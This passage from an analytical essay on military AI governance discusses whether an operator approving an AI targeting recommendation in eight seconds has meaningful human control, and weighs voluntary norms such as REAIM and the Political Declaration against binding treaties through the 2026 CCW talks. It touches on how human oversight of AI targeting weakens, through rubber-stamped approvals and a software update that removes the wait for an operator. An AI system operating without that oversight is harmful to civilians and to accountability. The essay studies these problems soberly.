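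Her government has a good defence under the Political Declaration, which sets no minimum amount of checking. The government can produce the training certificate, the test results and the log, and argue that she exercised appropriate care. The defence is much weaker on West's reading, because the commander who set up this procedure would have to know how the software's errors compare with those of the unit's own analysts. West also points to the existing legal duty to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is not civilian. Spending eight seconds on a score would be hard to reconcile with that duty if the unit had time to look at the house.

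The Blueprint raises a different problem. The operator cannot explain why the software chose this house, and under REAIM's principles, relevant personnel should be able to explain such choices. General training on the system's limits might satisfy the declaration, but it would not solve this problem. Her ministry could reply that a specialist elsewhere can trace the output, and that her approval satisfied the requirement for "appropriate human involvement".

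The five conditions give the clearest answer, which is that she did not have meaningful control. She knew almost nothing about the house or who was inside, so her approval was close to the empty button-press that Roff and Moyes ruled out. This would be true even if the house turned out to be full of weapons.

The eight seconds alone do not show whether her approval was proper. If she had watched the house on live video for an hour before the recommendation arrived, she might have had all the information she needed, and a quick approval could be proper. A rule that made every operator wait two minutes would prevent some careless approvals, but an operator could spend those two minutes looking at the same score.

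Everyone in this debate would hold some human responsible for a wrongful strike, but the operator may be the person least able to prevent it. Roff and Moyes extend accountability to the organisations that produce such systems. Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* uses an imagined strike that kills six noncombatants to argue that focusing only on the operator overlooks the designers and the planner who authorised the weapon for that area.

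Ploughshares' question about rejected recommendations would be useful here. One approval in eight seconds proves little, but an operator who approves hundreds of targets at that speed and rejects none is probably rubber-stamping them. An army that logs each decision could easily calculate how often its operators reject recommendations. No commitment in the declaration or the Blueprint specifically requires an army to calculate this rate or show it to anyone.

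## The objection that the commitments bind no one

A government can endorse a voluntary commitment, however clear, and drop it a year later without breaking any law. Marijan discussed this problem in a November 2023 opinion article for C4ISRNET, an American news site on defence technology. The United States had just announced the first group of countries to back its Political Declaration, and it seemed close to an agreement with China on military AI.

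### Allies and adversaries

Marijan began with the missing countries. She thought Russia and China were extremely unlikely to join an American-led text. In her view, Russia would not sign even a voluntary document, because it wanted no regulation of new military technology.

China had endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague and then the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks from a British summit that November. Marijan warned against taking these endorsements as a sign that China was a willing partner. Both texts were non-binding, and she expected China to accept only texts of that kind, and only on its own terms. Her evidence was a recent vote on the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons, held in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The resolution did little more than recognise the urgency of the subject and call for more talks, and 164 states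 voted for it, but China abstained.

She then argued that voluntary agreements and exchanges of information are much easier among allies, but the crises she worried about would arise between adversaries, as more of them sent autonomous systems into the same battlespaces. Each side would then need clear rules about what was permissible and open channels to the other side, which talks among allies could not provide. She concluded that military AI needed "hard laws" as well as voluntary texts, and predicted that states would see the benefit of some binding instruments "sooner rather than later".

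Despite these objections, Marijan did not reject voluntary norms. She called the Political Declaration and the UN resolution "important steps forward" and said the same of the expected deal with China.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and Marijan had just given good reasons to think that Russia and China would stay out. She answered that skilled diplomacy would have to bring potential adversaries in. That may be right, but her argument then supports talking to adversaries more than it supports any particular legal form.

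### The testimony and the treaty

Marijan returned to the subject on 7 November 2024, when she testified before the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on National Defence. According to the committee's *Evidence* (2024), the Conservative MP James Bezan asked whether countries such as Russia and China had any ethical concerns about the new technology. Marijan replied that Canada would join a "race to the bottom" if it took its standards from them. She added that international discussions had "largely focused on like-minded states".

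Alexis Brunelle-Duceppe, of the Bloc Québécois, pressed her on how diplomacy could persuade Beijing, which he accused of interfering in Canadian elections. She answered that there was no military solution, that Canada could work with other middle powers, and that she did not know what the alternative to diplomacy would be. Her answer was candid but gave the committee little reason to expect diplomacy to succeed.

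She said Canada had "sat on the sidelines" of the talks on autonomous weapons because its foreign and defence ministries lacked resources and its leaders had no political vision for the technology. The defence department had no clear policy on which AI systems were permissible. She recommended the Netherlands and South Korea as models. When Bezan asked whether Canada should join the technology-sharing part of AUKUS, the pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, she doubted it was necessary, partly because Canada was already working on these issues through the REAIM summits.

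Marijan called for a treaty in her magazine article that winter, but she did not ask the committee to support one. The treaty she wants would ban weapons that lack sufficient human control and regulate the rest. Cesar Jaramillo, Project Ploughshares' executive director, similarly called for restrictions "defining what is acceptable and what must be prohibited" in the same issue of *The Ploughshares Monitor* (2024). A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably leave out most decision-support software, so even if it were adopted, it would not make the broader REAIM texts redundant.

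Jaramillo's article also complained that states were disregarding the laws of war "systematically, persistently, shamelessly". He thought the Arms Trade Treaty, which requires governments to assess the risk that buyers will misuse weapons, had lost credibility because some of its loudest supporters kept arming abusers. Both the laws of war and the treaty are binding, which makes his criticisms awkward for supporters of binding law. Courts, parliaments and other governments can invoke a legal duty against a state that ignores it, which they can't do with an endorsement, but one of them still has to act.

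### What happened to her predictions

Marijan was right about Russia, which later led the resistance to a treaty. Her warning about China also held up. She had expected China to keep accepting non-binding texts that suited it, but it stopped accepting even those at the summits after The Hague.

It is less certain that China is a major obstacle to binding rules. Volpi Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, describes Beijing as strategically ambiguous, supporting some kind of international ban on and off while its army automates as much as it can. When the treaty talks reached their climax in November 2026, two European Union diplomats listed the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel as having resisted binding rules alongside Russia (Politico, cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). China's absence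 from the list does not show that it would ratify a treaty, but most of the governments listed are American allies, which does not fit the picture in Marijan's article very well.

The US–China agreement was a disappointment because it contained much less than reports had suggested. The reports Marijan relied on pointed to a ban on AI in weapons, drones and the command of nuclear forces. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in California that month, they agreed only to hold government talks on the risks of AI. A year later, in Lima, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this was a political statement, not a treaty. Marijan had correctly predicted that the result would be mostly voluntary and aspirational.

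In her article, Marijan took American commitment to voluntary norms for granted and asked how to reach everyone else. She did not foresee that the United States would turn away from the process itself. Volpi Hiebert links the US refusal to endorse the Pathways with a broader change at the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", and in January 2026 he issued a memo ordering the department to remove bureaucratic barriers to AI. In it he envisaged AI agents in everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

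This reversal supports her conclusion more strongly than the evidence she used in 2023. She argued then that voluntary commitments would not reach adversaries. The American case shows that they may not survive a change of government in the country that promoted them. It also weakens one of her premises, since even NATO members struggled to agree on a voluntary text in 2026.

### Why governments declined

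Most of the explanations for the refusals at A Coruña come from people outside the governments that refused. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Dawn's report from the summit. This is a situation in game theory where two parties would be better off if both held back, but each does better by not holding back, whatever the other does. A state that shows restraint with military AI may lose a war to a rival that doesn't, while a state that expects its rival to show restraint can still gain an advantage by cheating. Both therefore press on and end up with less reliable weapons on a more dangerous battlefield.

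The dilemma explains why armed forces are reluctant to limit themselves, but it doesn't explain as well why a government would refuse to sign the Pathways, which imposes no legal limits and lets each state judge its own compliance. A government could endorse such a text and then ignore it with few consequences. The governments that refused either thought that an endorsement would create real political pressure at home or among allies, or had other reasons.

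In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Michael Horowitz, a member of the REAIM commission, and Lauren Kahn argue that the Trump administration had so unsettled America's relationships, particularly in NATO, that other governments hesitated to sign principles Washington or Beijing might oppose. They also note that the American and Chinese delegations were much smaller than they had been in Seoul. Their argument explains the caution of smaller allies better than the prisoner's dilemma does. It leaves the American decision mostly unexplained, although Hegseth's memo makes that decision unsurprising.

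A treaty could ease the prisoner's dilemma only if each side could see whether the other was complying. That would be difficult with autonomous weapons, because a software update may be enough to make a drone stop waiting for an operator's approval. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would learn little about a drone's autonomy by looking at it. Marijan recognises the problem and demands external review, but that would not solve it for rivals who would never open their software to each other.

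### The case for voluntary norms

The most obvious advantage of a voluntary text is speed. Dozens of states endorsed the Political Declaration within nine months, even though diplomats renegotiated its wording in that time. By then, diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons at the CCW for about a decade without starting to negotiate a treaty.

Kahn defends the declaration as a confidence-building measure, the kind of arrangement Cold War rivals used to clarify their intentions and avoid an accidental war. Her examples include the hotline between Washington and Moscow, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and the advance notice of large troop movements that European states promised in the 1975 Helsinki Final Act. These examples answer Marijan well, because they were arrangements between adversaries and the Helsinki Final Act was not a treaty. But each dealt with a narrow problem that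 both sides already feared. The declaration covers all military uses of AI, and the main adversaries of the United States never joined it. Another of Kahn's examples, President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal for mutual surveillance flights, failed at the time because the Soviet Union rejected it.

Supporters also expect voluntary norms to change what armed forces do. Steene and Jenks stress that a government endorsing the declaration takes on practical work as well as a political position, since its defence organisations are supposed to adopt the measures. They cite the Pentagon's rule that senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before deployment. But the United States had this rule before it wrote the declaration, so in this case practice shaped the norm. Better evidence would be an army that changed its procedures because its government had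 endorsed the text. Neither article gives such an example, though both appeared within three months of the final wording, which was probably too early to find one. Kahn acknowledged that the endorsers still had to find a way to measure progress.

By February 2026, less work was being done under the declaration, and Horowitz and Kahn suggested that REAIM might take over some of the capacity-building work "previously done" under it.

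Another argument is that voluntary forums attract governments that would reject a treaty. REAIM's record supports this. South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the Seoul summit and the United States endorsed its text, yet the EU diplomats named all three among the governments resisting binding rules in 2026. They might not have taken part in a treaty negotiation.

A campaigner could conclude from the same list that these governments like voluntary norms because they can use them to delay binding law. The declaration's wording does not require this. Its endorsers promised to promote the measures "without prejudice to ongoing discussions" elsewhere, and Kahn called the declaration a first step that UN work on autonomous weapons could reinforce. In November 2026, however, the United States proposed five more years of CCW talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc. That proposal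 offered voluntary rules in place of binding ones, which makes Marijan's hope that the two would develop together look optimistic.

Horowitz and Kahn add that armed forces are adopting AI quickly and mainly want to learn how to use it safely, while UN diplomats concentrate on restrictions. If the two groups drift apart, they warn, the diplomats may write treaty rules that do not fit the technology, and armed forces will meanwhile operate under differing national policies with little chance to learn from each other. Horowitz and Kahn see REAIM as a way to connect the two groups.

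This is a sensible warning about drafting, since a definition of autonomy that made sense in 2015 could easily miss the systems in use now. It is less convincing as a reason to delay, because rapid adoption also makes clear limits more urgent. Without the Americans and the Chinese, REAIM has also lost contact with much of the practice that Horowitz and Kahn want diplomats to understand. They advise middle powers to carry on and not to worry too much about whether the great powers participate. That may be good advice, but in giving it they give up much of the claim that voluntary norms bring in reluctant states.

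### The treaty route after November 2026

The CCW's mandate to examine autonomous weapons ran out in 2026, and its 128 member states had to decide what came next at a review conference in Geneva that began on 16 November. Halfway through the week, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign Stop Killer Robots, put support for binding rules at about three-quarters of that number, which was not enough under the consensus rule.

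Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept observers, including the European Union, out of the formal meetings, so diplomats continued informally. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes to the text. He works for a fund that supports a treaty and is a severe critic of the CCW, but the sequence he gives is detailed:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish within one year.
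- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday, the text mentioned a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law.
- At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, it proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer settled whether the instrument would be binding.
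- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

States adopted this last version. A group of government experts will work on an instrument and report in 2028. The instrument could still become a binding protocol, but Russia or the United States can veto that at any stage. Russia reportedly could not accept negotiation or a text containing prohibitions and restrictions, and both ideas are close to the core of the treaty Marijan wants.

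Supporters of a treaty accepted the deal because they feared ending up with nothing. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands," said Brazil's disarmament ambassador, Frederico Meyer, in The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for binding rules within a year and regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate them (ICRC, 2026). The conference stalled over whether to negotiate at all, which had little to do with Horowitz and Kahn's worry about diplomats losing touch with technology.

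Løvold concludes that states which want a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. The General Assembly is the obvious place, because it decides by vote and no single state can block a decision. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding, and the 164 votes in 2023 were for further discussion, so they are weak evidence of how many governments would ratify a treaty. The separate UN discussion of military AI beyond autonomous weapons, to which Ploughshares contributed in 2025, has so far consisted of written views and informal exchanges.

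The Assembly can adopt a treaty by vote when states block consensus. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty this way a few days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus in March 2013. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The United States signed it, then told the UN in 2019 that it would not become a party. So a sceptical power can still join a treaty years later, but an American signature does not guarantee American support any more than an endorsement does.

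### Whether A Coruña counts against voluntary norms

The 2026 summit is evidence against the claims that voluntary norms last and that they keep the major military powers involved. It is weaker evidence for treaties, because nine months later several of the same governments would not even agree to negotiate one. The change in American policy damaged efforts towards both voluntary norms and a treaty, and Russia had never wanted either.

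The two failures differed because of procedure. At A Coruña, the governments that supported the Pathways could adopt it without anyone else's consent, whereas in Geneva a large majority wanted binding rules but could not begin writing them. It would be fairer to compare the Pathways with a treaty that the General Assembly adopted by vote. The United States and Russia would probably stay out of that treaty too, at least at first, so it would do little for the crisis between adversaries that Marijan described in 2023. But its members would owe each other legal duties, and a new government that disliked those duties would have to withdraw formally, whereas the United States abandoned the Blueprint without having to announce that it was leaving.
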